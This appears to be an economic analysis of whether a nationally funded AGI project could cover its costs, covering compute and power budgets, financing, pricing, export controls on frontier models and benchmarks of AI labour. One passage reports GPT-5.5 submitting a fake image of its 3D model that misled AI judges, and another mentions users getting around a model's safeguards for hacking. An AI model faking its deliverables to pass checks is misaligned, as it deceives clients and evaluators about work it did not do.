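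Money alone might not produce the model in time. Developers scale up through a series of experiments and trial runs, some of which have to wait for the results of others. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and required much more human work than OpenAI expected.

### Limits of power and chip supply

The study estimates that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and enough capacity for the project might cost $8 billion. Large power plants have typically taken about five years to build, but Berg and Ho think the government could move faster by using the Defense Production Act to put its orders first.

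The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates supported about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 29 gigawatts, or about 15 if newer chips were twice as efficient. Berg and Ho may have lowered their power estimate because they assumed 40% use of capacity, which they list among their assumptions about power. But a chip doing 40% of its possible arithmetic still draws most of its full power.

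Data centre prices also suggest that the project would need much more power than the study allowed for. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives an up-front cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, while the example in the previous section used $55 billion. At those prices, three years of Apollo-sized spending would buy between 13 and 19 gigawatts. The extra power plants would add little to a bill of $732 billion, but the project would have to find the extra power quickly.

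Chips are probably the harder problem. Berg and Ho leave out the effect a huge new buyer would have on prices. They also mention that a war over Taiwan could cut off supplies, although it might make a government keener to start the project. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, is already becoming a constraint, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned capital expenditure to higher memory chip prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026).

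Other buyers have also reserved much of the future supply. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that Google alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, for computing infrastructure, energy and other supplies. A state project could outbid such buyers, wait behind them or use its legal powers to go first. If its purchases raised prices by 20%, the same budget would buy a sixth less.

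### Whether Apollo's share would still buy a lead

Private spending has overtaken both historical shares. The table uses Fitzgerald's figures for the cloud companies and Epoch AI's for the two developers. The rows overlap because the developers mostly rent their compute, and much of their rent pays for data centres the cloud companies built.

| | $ billion a year |
|---|---:|
| Anthropic's compute, at the rate of July–September 2026 | 40 |
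| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | 50 |
| Manhattan Project's share of GDP | 122 |
| Amazon's capital expenditure, 2026 | 220 |
| Apollo's share of GDP | 244 |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together, 2026 | 720–740 |
| The same four companies, likely total for 2027 | 1,000 |

The cloud companies had reached Apollo's level of spending before Berg and Ho published. They spent $241 billion in 2024, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

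Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, found that the capital spending of five cloud companies equalled about 2% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, though not all of that money goes into AI or into the United States. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, counted only American data centres, computers and networking equipment for AI, and found about 0.8%. Even on this narrower measure, private companies were already spending as large a share of GDP as the Apollo programme did.

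The project's lead would depend on how much compute it had compared with its strongest rival. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it quadrupled twice more, OpenAI would have about 28 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, slightly more than Berg and Ho estimated for the whole national project. This is only an extrapolation, but it is close to OpenAI's plans. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. A state project that began buying in January 2027 would reach its 13 to 19 gigawatts at the end of 2029, two years after OpenAI would have reached a similar scale.

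Merging the existing laboratories would be quicker. At the end of 2025 the five largest American developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them, 3.5 times what OpenAI had. OpenAI's compute was growing by slightly more than that factor every year, which is consistent with Berg and Ho's view that consolidation alone would bring progress forward by about a year. But the government would then have to pay the laboratories' compute bills and compensate their owners.

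Growth in private developers' compute may slow. Epoch AI argues that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, they can keep quadrupling their own compute only if capital expenditure more than doubles every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. That is not feasible unless economic growth accelerates dramatically. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) describes a trend that would take Anthropic past $244 billion a year by early 2028. Anthropic's contracts so far average less than half that amount per year for the rest of the decade.

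On balance, Apollo's share would pay for a project about as large as a leading company, and probably a late one. The project could still get ahead by using all its chips for research, since OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research in 2025 and the rest to serve customers. But it would then have no chips left to serve paying customers. To do both, it would need more chips than Berg and Ho's budget covers.

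### Security costs and private investors

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report for the company Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) estimated a higher cost, based on the industry's spending. The cloud companies were then expected to invest $300 billion in 2025, almost 20% of US federal discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress votes on each year. Harris and Harris expected a national project to cost significantly more than $300 billion a year because it would also need security and oversight. They doubted that the government could pay for all of it. The amount that four cloud companies are investing in 2026 equals nearly half of that same discretionary budget.

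One proposal would divide the cost between private investors and the government. Investors would fund AI capabilities work and receive the profits from any model the project could sell securely. If the project began as a merger of laboratories, it might divide the revenue according to the laboratories' market values. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on keeping the AI under control, because investors have little reason to fund these.

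Private investment would spare the legislature most of the cost, but the project would not be self-funding. Profits paid to investors could not pay for the next generation of models unless the investors reinvested them. If investors wanted 10% a year on $732 billion, the project would owe them $73 billion annually before it had recovered any of the original cost.

For the government's share of the cost, Harris and Harris recommend "no-year funding", which an agency can keep if it hasn't spent it by the end of the fiscal year. They acknowledge that this takes some power away from Congress. No-year funding takes away less than sales income would, because Congress still decides how much to give. They also think Congress would approve an unprecedented sum only after AI had shown abilities comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction, and that by then it would be too late to build the project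 securely.

Some of the security they want is cheap. They describe a $20,000 attack that could disable a multi-billion-dollar facility for six months, and a fix that costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Other measures affect the whole design. To stop spies from reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions, builders would have to physically separate the servers from the inner and outer walls. Several teams studying whether they could convert an existing data centre to this standard had provisionally concluded that they could not. The project would therefore need new sites, preferably far from cities, with vetted staff and components from trusted suppliers, although some components have no supplier outside China.

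Epoch AI gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of servers, including $14 billion for buildings, power equipment and other items besides the computers. If security raised that $14 billion by half, a gigawatt would cost $51 billion, and $732 billion would buy about 14 gigawatts instead of 17. The increase could be much larger if the project also had to pay for a separate chip supply chain.

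### Cash cost and accounting cost

The project's accounts would at first show a much lower cost than the money leaving its bank account. Suppose that it spends $244 billion a year entirely on chips and data centres, and that accountants spread each purchase evenly over five years:

| Year | Cash paid for assets, $ billion | Charge in the accounts, $ billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 244 | 49 |
| 2 | 244 | 98 |
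| 3 | 244 | 146 |
| 4 | 244 | 195 |
| 5 | 244 | 244 |

After three years the project has bought $732 billion of assets, and the annual charge is $146 billion. If it borrowed the whole sum at 4%, it would also owe about $29 billion a year in interest. A project that earned $200 billion that year, after paying the cost of serving customers, could report a profit on these items and still be $73 billion short of cash.

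The advantage disappears by the fifth year if the project keeps building. If it stops building, the charges eventually fall to zero, but its chips also lose all their value.

The annual charge depends heavily on how long the assets are assumed to last, so a finance ministry could make the same purchases look much cheaper or more expensive by changing that assumption. According to Fitzgerald, about 65% of Google's recent spending on AI infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which Google expects to last six years, and the rest went on data centres with lives of seven to forty years. With Google's split and six-year server life, and twenty years for the data centres, the third-year charge would fall from $146 billion to $92 billion. If everything became obsolete after three years, it would be $244 billion.

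The 4% interest rate is also an assumption, and private borrowers pay more. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined a $34.5 billion loan for chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Most of the lenders accepted 5.75% because Broadcom had agreed to cover much of any loss. Lenders without that protection, who would also be repaid last, wanted 8.5%. At these rates, interest on $732 billion would be $42 billion to $62 billion a year. Borrowing at 4% would save the state $13 billion to $33 billion a year, but the project would then fail the fourth test.

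The remaining costs are power and staff. Epoch AI estimates that operating a gigawatt of capacity costs $0.9 billion a year, including electricity, or about $15 billion for 17 gigawatts. The table includes $6 billion for researchers, data and offices, close to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's development work in 2025. One column does not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Third year of an Apollo-sized project, $ billion | Cash | Accounts |
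|---|---:|---:|
| Chips and data centres | 244 | 146 |
| Interest at 4% | 29 | 29 |
| Electricity and other operating costs | 15 | 15 |
| Researchers, data and offices | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 294 | 197 |

### How much the project would have to sell

The project covers its costs when the money left after serving customers equals everything else it has to pay:

sales × gross margin = annual cost,

so

sales needed = annual cost ÷ gross margin.

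The illustrations below assume the Apollo-sized project costs $244 billion a year, a figure between the two totals in the budget. The smallest project, a follower, spends $5 billion a year, nearly twice DeepSeek's rate of spending on chips and servers in early 2026.

| Annual cost, $ billion | Sales needed at a 30% margin | At 50% | At 85% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 244 (Apollo's share) | 813 | 488 | 287 |
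| 122 (Manhattan Project's share) | 407 | 244 | 144 |
| 5 (follower) | 17 | 10 | 6 |

A 30% margin is close to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI while GPT-5 was its leading model, and Anthropic reported 85% for the first half of 2026. The middle figure is fairly cautious for a project as successful as Anthropic. Even if Anthropic had used every chip to serve customers in the third quarter, it would have kept 42% of its revenue after paying for compute.

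At a 50% margin, the Apollo-sized project would need sales of $488 billion a year to cover its development costs of $244 billion. You and Bye put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, less than a quarter of the sales needed. Serving customers would cost the other $244 billion a year, and the project would need enough chips to do it.

The formula also understates the target because it leaves out the cost of finding customers. If sales staff and marketing took 10% of revenue, only 40% would remain for development, and the target would rise to $610 billion.

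Sales well below the target would still cover part of the project's cost. If the Apollo-sized project took over all of Anthropic's customers, whose spending in October ran at about $80 billion a year, it would have $40 billion a year left after serving them at a 50% margin, or $68 billion at 85%. Congress would still have to provide between $176 billion and $204 billion a year.

The follower would need to sell far less, but its market is also far smaller. Epoch AI found in October that China's six leading AI companies together earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. Based on those two companies' August revenue, a tenth would be roughly $10 billion a year. The follower would cost $5 billion a year, so at a 50% margin it would have to sell as much as all six Chinese companies combined to break even. If it sold nothing, the legislature would have to cover the full $5 billion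 a year, about 2% of the Apollo-sized budget.

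## How a state would differ from a company as a seller

The sales targets in the previous section use companies' margins, but a government would sell on different terms. It could borrow more cheaply and might have fewer competitors. It would also have to guard military secrets and answer to voters who wanted low prices.

### Borrowing, taxes and marketing

Cheap borrowing helps an AI project less than it helps a dam or a railway. Chips lose their value within a few years, so the loan must be repaid quickly and interest makes up less than half of each instalment. The one-gigawatt data centre in the rental example cost its owner $12.0 billion a year at 7.25% interest. At 4%, the rate assumed earlier for a state, it would cost $10.8 billion, or 10% less. But the project would need state help to get this saving, so it would fail the fourth test.

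The state could also press its suppliers for lower prices. Bostrom notes that the Defense Production Act lets it control prices in extreme cases. If it got Nvidia's equipment 20% cheaper, the same gigawatt would cost about $1.7 billion a year less, which is more than the saving on interest. But Nvidia would then have less reason to expand production, and the project would need the extra supply.

A state project would probably pay no tax on its surplus, but this would give it little advantage over a company while the project is growing. Although US companies pay a 21% federal tax on profits, since 2025 they have been able to deduct the full cost of equipment such as chips in the year they buy it. A company that spends its whole surplus on chips therefore owes very little. The exemption would matter only if the project earned more than it invested, and the Treasury would then lose the amount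 the project saved.

A state could also do without free users and most marketing, which together cost OpenAI up to $10 billion in 2025, less than half its operating loss. But it might find free users hard to refuse. Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the commentator Ezra Klein for a "public option", a government-developed model that would compete with private ones. Taxpayers who had funded such a model would probably expect to use it for little or nothing.

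### What merged laboratories could charge

Merging the leading laboratories could improve the project's finances far more than any of these savings. Bostrom suggests that competition among several AGI companies might eliminate a substantial part of their potential profits, which a single nationalised developer could keep.

Suppose a state merged OpenAI and Anthropic, whose combined annualised revenue was $105 billion in August 2026, and that serving customers took half of that. The benefit of raising prices would depend on how much less customers then used the models:

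| Price | Usage kept | Revenue, $ billion | Cost of serving | Left for development |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 100% | 105 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 25% higher | 90% | 118 | 47 | 71 |
| Doubled | 67% | 140 | 35 | 105 |
| Doubled | 40% | 84 | 21 | 63 |

Even the best of these results covers less than half of the $244 billion a year that an Apollo-sized project would cost.

A merger would also let each model sell for longer. GPT-5 needed ten months as the leading model to repay its development cost, but it had only four. A project without a domestic rival could have kept it in the lead for all ten. Merging would also avoid paying for the same research twice.

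The project could not raise prices very far if customers could switch to a competitor. Google would be the obvious alternative if the merger left it out, and DeepSeek sells a somewhat weaker model for much less. The government could keep Chinese models out of American offices, but it could not stop offices in Brazil or Indonesia from using them.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Private developers already face some of the restrictions a state project would. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic put its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on general sale at twice the price of its Opus models. Three days later it received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the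 models. Officials believed users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it for hacking. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

In late June the department partly lifted the ban, but the government controlled which companies could have access (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). The department lifted the rest of the ban on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter against the reported method of attack.

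On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and it waited until 8 July for permission to launch the model more widely, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government has since completed a framework for such cases but has not published it. Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) lists what this leaves unclear, including which models the framework covers.

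Anthropic has given no figure for the sales it lost. It warns in its prospectus that similar orders could seriously harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), but does not estimate the harm.

The closest thing to an outside estimate is FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). The forecasting company had expected Anthropic's annualised revenue to be $93 billion in May 2027, and it kept that forecast after the ban because the older models were still selling. But it cut its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's stock market value from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion once the ban ended. Annualised revenue had already reached $80 billion by the end of October, which supports the revenue forecast.

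The accounts allow a rough guess at the direct loss. Anthropic sold an average of $127 million a day in the second quarter and $185 million a day in the third, or $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion over the 18 days. If the two models would have supplied a fifth of those sales, and customers instead did the same work with Opus at half the price, Anthropic lost between $230 million and $330 million, which is 2% to 3% of its second-quarter revenue. The share could easily have been lower, because the models had been on sale for only three days.

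Longer delays would cost a state project much more, because models go out of date quickly. An 18-day pause would have taken up a seventh of GPT-5's time at the frontier, and a four-month security review would have taken up nearly all of it. A project that held back every model for six months would be selling only outdated models, the kind that bring Anthropic less than a fifth of its revenue.

A government might well hold models back for that long. Bostrom thinks the United States might restrict sales of the best AI abroad, and perhaps even to its own citizens. In June, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order (Fortune, 2026). In a state project, the people who wanted to sell and the people who feared the consequences would work for the same government, and if the project had been created for national security, the second group would probably win most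 of the arguments. The project's one advantage is that it could settle the question before a launch, so it would be less likely to withdraw a model days after putting it on sale.

### Buyers who distrust the seller

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). If that share still held in October 2026, foreign sales were running at about $27 billion a year. At gross margins of 50% to 85%, a state project that took over the business and lost half of those sales would have $7 billion to $11 billion less to spend on development each year.

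The June withdrawal gave foreign buyers a reason to look elsewhere. Asianet Newsable reported renewed calls for sovereign AI, meaning models that a country controls itself, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits could shift foreign sales to Chinese developers. Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains that the president's order of 2 June had the security agencies build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, so foreign buyers also can't check whether a model will fall under the rules.

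These worries did not stop Anthropic's total revenue from growing by 47% in the following quarter. Foreign customers have just learned that the US government can cut them off from a private company's model, so public ownership might not add much to their fear of losing access. Spying is a stronger reason for distrust, because customers send confidential documents to these models, and many foreign companies would not want those documents on a computer that the US government owns.

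American companies are also wary of a supplier caught up in politics. In February 2026 the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. AllMind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions* reports that one client cut a $10 million deal in half, and that two financial firms refused to sign contracts worth a combined $80 million unless they could cancel at will. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cost "multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic was suing the government, which gave it a reason to choose a high figure, and its results for the year show no obvious damage. But control of a state project could change at every election,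 and customers signing contracts for several years would have to allow for that.

### Public pay and political prices

Most US federal employees cannot earn a salary of more than about $200,000. The economist Jeremy Nighohossian objects in the *Washington Examiner* article that a government would have to hire from the same small pool of engineers as the richest companies in history. A large project could afford to match their pay. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI gave its staff shares at a rate of $10.4 billion a year. Paying that amount in cash would add about 4% to the cost of the Apollo-sized project, but it would triple the cost of the $5 billion follower.

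Congress can exempt an agency from the normal pay scale, as it did for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company whose chief executive has often been the highest-paid federal employee. If Congress refused to exempt an AGI project, the project would save money on salaries at first but probably lose sales later, as its models fell behind.

Nighohossian also expects politicians to influence where the data centres go, who works in them and whose equipment they use. If this influence raised building costs by a little over 10%, it would cancel the saving from cheap borrowing.

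Low prices could hurt the project's finances more than any of this. A project with sales at Anthropic's October rate of $80 billion a year and a 50% margin would have $40 billion a year left for development. If it cut prices by 20% and usage stayed the same, that would fall to $24 billion. Lower prices would bring in more customers, but usage would have to grow by two thirds to restore the $40 billion.

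A legislature might go further and set prices at the cost of the service, which many people would consider fair for something the public owned. Going by Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, prices that covered only the cost of serving customers would be 85% lower. The project would then pass the first test, by covering that cost, but taxpayers would have to pay for all of its research. A merged project would therefore gain from its power over prices only if legislators were willing to defend high prices to the companies, schools and hospitals that paid them.

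### Selling to the government's own agencies

Sales to public agencies can help a project pass the first three tests, but they don't count toward the fourth, because the legislature provided the money. Suppose a project costs $20 billion a year and sells $12 billion of model access to private customers and $8 billion to public agencies. Its accounts balance, but taxpayers would have been no worse off if the legislature had given the $8 billion to the project directly.

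Only part of this money is a subsidy. If the ministries would otherwise have bought the same service from Anthropic at the same price, the government spends nothing extra. The spending becomes a disguised appropriation when a ministry buys more than it needs, pays more than the market price or has no choice of supplier. In the United States this could be hard to detect, because Congress funds the agencies through twelve separate bills. The project's income would be spread across all of them, and no single vote would cover the total.

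Under the Economy Act, a US agency that buys from another pays the actual cost and no profit. The project could therefore recover the cost of serving other agencies, but it would need a separate law before it could charge them enough to pay for its next model.

Government spending on AI models is still small, though Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* found significant growth in federal AI contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Such deals are hard for the public to examine. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) used records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. According to AllMind, Anthropic cut its forecast of annualised public-sector revenue in 2026 from more than $500 million to about $350 million after the dispute in February. The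 lower figure is less than half a percent of its October sales rate.

These figures partly reflect discounts that are now ending. Developers had offered federal agencies their models for $1 to win their business. *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (Blake, 2026) reports a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that agencies will move to commercial prices through 2027. In September, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already replaced its flat fee with a discounted charge for usage. The government's purchasing agency is used to bargaining hard, and says its bulk deals for software, including AI, have saved more than $1.6 billion (Robles, 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*).

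Usage will probably grow too. McKinsey estimates that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use five to thirty times as many tokens per task as a chatbot uses to answer a simple question. If Anthropic's $350 million of public-sector business grew thirtyfold, it would reach $10.5 billion. At a 50% margin, that would leave about $5 billion for development, or 2% of the budget of an Apollo-sized project. Even if the federal government spent its entire information technology budget, a little over $100 billion a year, on the models, the same margin would cover only about a fifth of what that project needs.

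The same $5 billion would cover the whole cost of the follower, a cheaper model some months behind the frontier. A government could therefore build this model, order its ministries to use it, and announce that the project paid for itself, even with no private customers.

### Who pays during the years of loss

OpenAI's operating losses from the beginning of 2024 to September 2026 total about $65 billion. A state project with similar losses would have to find money to cover them. It could raise some by renting out chips, but only those it was not using for training.

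Companies sell shares, and AI companies have done so without giving up much control. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October gives its seven founders a single special share carrying 50.1% of shareholders' votes on most matters. Its business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, and a separate trust can appoint a majority of the board. The investors who promised Anthropic about $200 billion in 2026 can sell their shares if they dislike its plans, but can do little to change those plans.

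A legislature that funded the project could insist on much more. The simplest way is to vote each year on the money to cover its losses, which would have been about $21 billion for a project with OpenAI's 2025 accounts. Legislators could attach conditions each time, such as a limit on the next training run or a requirement that an independent board approve it.

The legislature could instead guarantee the project's loans. It would then need to approve less money at the start, because US budget rules require Congress to provide only the expected loss on a guarantee. If officials expected to lose 10% on loans of $100 billion, Congress would approve $10 billion. If the project failed completely, taxpayers would owe the other $90 billion without a further vote. The amount Congress approved would depend on the officials' estimate of the risk, and supporters of the project would want that estimate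 to be low.

Congress could also let the project borrow on its own account, as it did with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1959. The TVA sells bonds to private investors and repays them from electricity sales. The government does not formally guarantee the bonds, although lenders have generally assumed it would not let the TVA fail.

Under all three arrangements, a US project would need Congress to approve its compute contracts. The Antideficiency Act generally forbids federal agencies to promise money that Congress has not yet provided, so an agency could not sign commitments like Anthropic's without special authority. Congress would therefore have to decide on a large expansion before anyone built it.

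### Whether the legislature keeps its leverage

One objection is that all this leverage is temporary, because a project whose sales covered its costs would stop asking for money.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the leverage would last longer than this. Its sales roughly covered its current costs in 2026, but it still sought about $200 billion from investors that year. A state project in the same position would have passed the second test but would still have needed the largest funding vote in its history.

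Even a project that passed the third test might still be subject to legislative control. The US Patent and Trademark Office covers its costs from the fees it charges, but Congress decides each year how much of that money it may spend. Over about two decades before 2011, Congress let the office spend roughly $1 billion less than it collected. The TVA has more freedom because it can spend its sales income without an annual vote, but Congress has capped its debt at $30 billion since 1979. It has to pay for new power stations within that limit, find private partners or ask Congress to raise the limit.

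These examples differ mainly in what happens if legislators do nothing. The patent office would lose its authority to spend, while the TVA would carry on as before. Congress could put an AGI project in the patent office's position by making its right to keep its sales income expire every two years. Congress would have to write that clause into the founding law, while the project still needed congressional funding, because a president who had come to value the project's independence could veto it later.

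The objection is stronger as a point about politics. By the time a project covered its costs, thousands of companies and most ministries might depend on its models, and cutting off its money would mean switching those models off. Bostrom notes that defence contractors protect themselves by placing factories in key political districts, and a state project could do the same with data centres. Two years is also a long time in AI, nearly six times as long as GPT-5 remained a leading model. Presidents have other means of control. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration took charge of model releases in 2026 without explicit authority from Congress.

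If legislators voted separately on running the existing models and on building the next one, they could credibly threaten to reject the next one, because doing so would not cut off a hospital that relied on the existing models.

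## How capable the models would have to be

An Apollo-sized project with a 50% gross margin would need sales of $488 billion a year, more than four times what OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning in August 2026. Whether customers would pay that much depends partly on how much of their staff's work the models could do.

### The target as a share of pay

American employees receive about $16 trillion a year in pay and benefits, according to the US national accounts, so the target is about 3% of that. The project could also sell abroad. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts worldwide pay at around $50 trillion. If between a quarter and a third of that goes to people who work at a computer, which is only a guess, the target is 3% to 4% of their pay.

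For an employee who costs $100,000 a year, that means spending $3,000 to $4,000 a year on AI from a single seller, and the same share of the cost of every other computer worker in the world. OpenAI's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was at most $400 per paying user.

The $5 billion follower's target, $10 billion a year, is less than 0.1% of the same pay.

### Three levels of capability

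The models could be useful to an employer at roughly three levels. At the first, an assistant speeds up a person who remains responsible for the work. At the second, an agent completes a whole project from the client's instructions. At the third, AI systems replace most remote workers, including in the parts of their jobs that involve clients and colleagues.

The table shows what share of the work's value the Apollo-sized project would have to collect at each level. The percentages in the first column are assumptions, as is the figure of $15 trillion a year for what computer work costs employers worldwide.

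| Level | Value of the work, $ trillion a year | Share to collect as the only seller | Share to collect with a third of the market |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assistants: staff get 10% more done | 1.5 | 33% | 98% |
| Agents: AI completes 20% of the work | 3.0 | 16% | 49% |
| Replacement: AI does 60% of the work | 9.0 | 5% | 16% |

Selling assistants could pay for the project only if it had hardly any competitors. Otherwise it would have to charge customers 98% of what they gained, which they would not pay. With agents, a third of the market might be enough if customers were willing to pay half of what the same work costs them now. At the third level, the project could charge much less than people charge for the same work and still reach the target.

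### What assistants can do now

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. Fable 5.1, for instance, produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow.

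Epoch had dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard. The tests cover only a few tasks at one small research organisation, but they suggest that even the best models still work mostly as assistants there.

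Customers already pay a lot for models that need this much checking. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $80 billion in October, and OpenAI's was $40 billion in the third quarter. Neither company reports how this revenue splits between assistants and agents, but even if all $120 billion came from assistants, it would be a quarter of the target.

The best models are also too expensive for much ordinary work. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on one widely used set of tests. To cover that cost, it would have to save more than half an hour per task for an employee who costs $50 an hour. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. They expect AI's impact to become even more concentrated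 in a few fields.

### How the Remote Labor Index measures agents

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best available measure of the second level, because it tests AI on whole projects that people were paid to do. Its 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, include architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Half took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and together they cost $143,991.

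The AI gets the same written brief and files as the freelancer. Three people compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Partly finished projects get no credit. A model's score, called its automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Pairs of judges agreed about 94% of the time.

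The best score in October 2025 was 2.5%, by an agent called Manus. The projects it completed were mostly cheaper ones and made up only 1.2% of the total value. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

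| | Best score on the index | OpenAI and Anthropic, annualised revenue, $ billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Late 2025 | 2.5% | 29 |
| Summer 2026 | 15.8% | 105 |
| Autumn 2026 | 41.3% | 120 |

The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, while sales roughly quadrupled in 10 months. Most of the sales growth came while agents were still failing at least five out of six projects, so most customers can't have been paying for success on the index. The index leaves out back-end programming, for example, because judges can't easily assess it on a web page. The latest improvement may also be too recent to show in the revenue figures, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only on 9 November.

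Some of the progress came from spending more on each project. In July's tests, a second AI agent checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. If Fable 5 had used the full $150 every time, each success would have cost about $950, because it failed on most projects. The median freelancer charged $200. At the same spending and a success rate of 41.3%, each success would cost about $360, which is still too much for a typical project but not for many of the larger ones.

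A client also has to find out which projects the AI has done properly. The Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges in July, but the judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake image of its 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model itself. Human judges in the original study took 11 minutes per project on average, but they could compare the AI's work with a professional's finished version, which a paying client wouldn't have.

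No current system is at the third level. Even a score of 100% would not show that AI could replace most remote workers, because the index excludes projects that involve working in a team or dealing with the client. If an agent needs an employee to handle the teamwork or the client, the employer still has to pay that employee.

### The argument from the value of labour

Some people in the industry think that AGI would pay for itself almost whatever it cost to build. AI that outperforms people at nearly all paid work could bring its developers trillions of dollars. In their study of GPT-5, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho write that this revenue could far exceed development costs, even if margins were thin and each model sold for only a short time.

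The argument depends on three premises:

1. AGI could do work worth trillions of dollars a year.
2. Customers would pay for that work.
3. The seller would keep enough of the payment to cover its costs.

The first is true by the definition of AGI, if the work is valued at what people earn for it today. But that value would change once AI could do the work cheaply. Suppose AI completed all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index for $30 each. Clients would pay $7,200 for work that had cost them $143,991, so the AI company's sales would be 5% of what the freelancers had earned. Clients would have to order twenty times as many projects to spend as much as before. They might order that much more software, but probably not that many more floor plans.

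### An economic model of automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) gives some of the strongest support for the first premise. Its economic model simulates how investment in AI affects the world economy. In the simulation, investment pays for chips and research, which produce AI models that can do more kinds of work. Developers then run many copies of these models as "digital workers". Output grows, and part of it pays for more chips and research.

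The model treats the economy as a large set of tasks and combines them in this way:

total labour = (average of xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where xᵢ is the amount of task i that people and digital workers do. By default, ρ is −0.65. A negative value means that tasks depend on one another, so a shortage of one limits the benefit of having plenty of the rest. A hospital with unlimited AI diagnosis still needs nurses, for instance.

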